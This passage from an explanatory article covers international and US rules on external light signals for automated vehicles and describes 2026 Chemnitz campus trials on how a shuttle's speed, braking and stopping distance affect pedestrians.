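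The omission follows the expert advice in UNECE's *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling* (2022) against requiring any light signals beyond those on ordinary vehicles. The experts recommended common technical rules for a lamp showing the system's status, for countries that wanted one. They also advised continuing to monitor research on how AVs and other road users interact, and suggested that existing lights might show that an AV was beginning an emergency stop because something had gone wrong.

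The new rules have two legal forms. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, which has not yet taken effect. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation will be blocked only if more than a fifth of them do. The second is a global technical regulation, which applies in a participating country only once that country incorporates it into its own law. The United States takes part in this second arrangement and can decline to adopt the text. The draft described in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covered driving, the system's interaction with its users, testing and monitoring.

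External signals could still enter the rules later. The drafting group has asked for authority to prepare amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. Its list of missing items is only a set of topics to consider, not a commitment to require a display. Separately, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on human-machine interfaces and accessible design. The agency is accepting comments until July 2027.

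Until then, an AV's basic obligation is to drive safely around A, B and C, whether or not it signals to them. A company can leave out the display and still meet the UN requirements. If it adds one, the display has to satisfy the lighting rules, but the company doesn't have to prove that B can tell the signal is for A.

### The Chemnitz shuttle trials

Trials in Germany suggest that pedestrians may care more about how a vehicle drives than whether it is automated. Researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin tested an automated shuttle on the Chemnitz campus in July and August 2026. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) describes two of the studies, which examined the shuttle's driving, not an external display.

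In one study, the shuttle approached participants at different speeds and appeared to drive itself, to have a driver on board or to be controlled remotely. The apparent driving mode had no significant effect on how participants experienced the encounter. At higher speeds, they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient. These first results weaken the case for a marker lamp as an aid to crossing, at least around a shuttle on a campus, but don't affect its value to the police.

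The other study varied how the shuttle braked and how far from the participant it stopped. Preliminary results show that both substantially affected how people perceived the encounter. Where an AV stops for A also affects how fast it passes B. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it passes B at 20 km/h when it stops 5 m short of A and at 25 km/h when it stops 2 m short.
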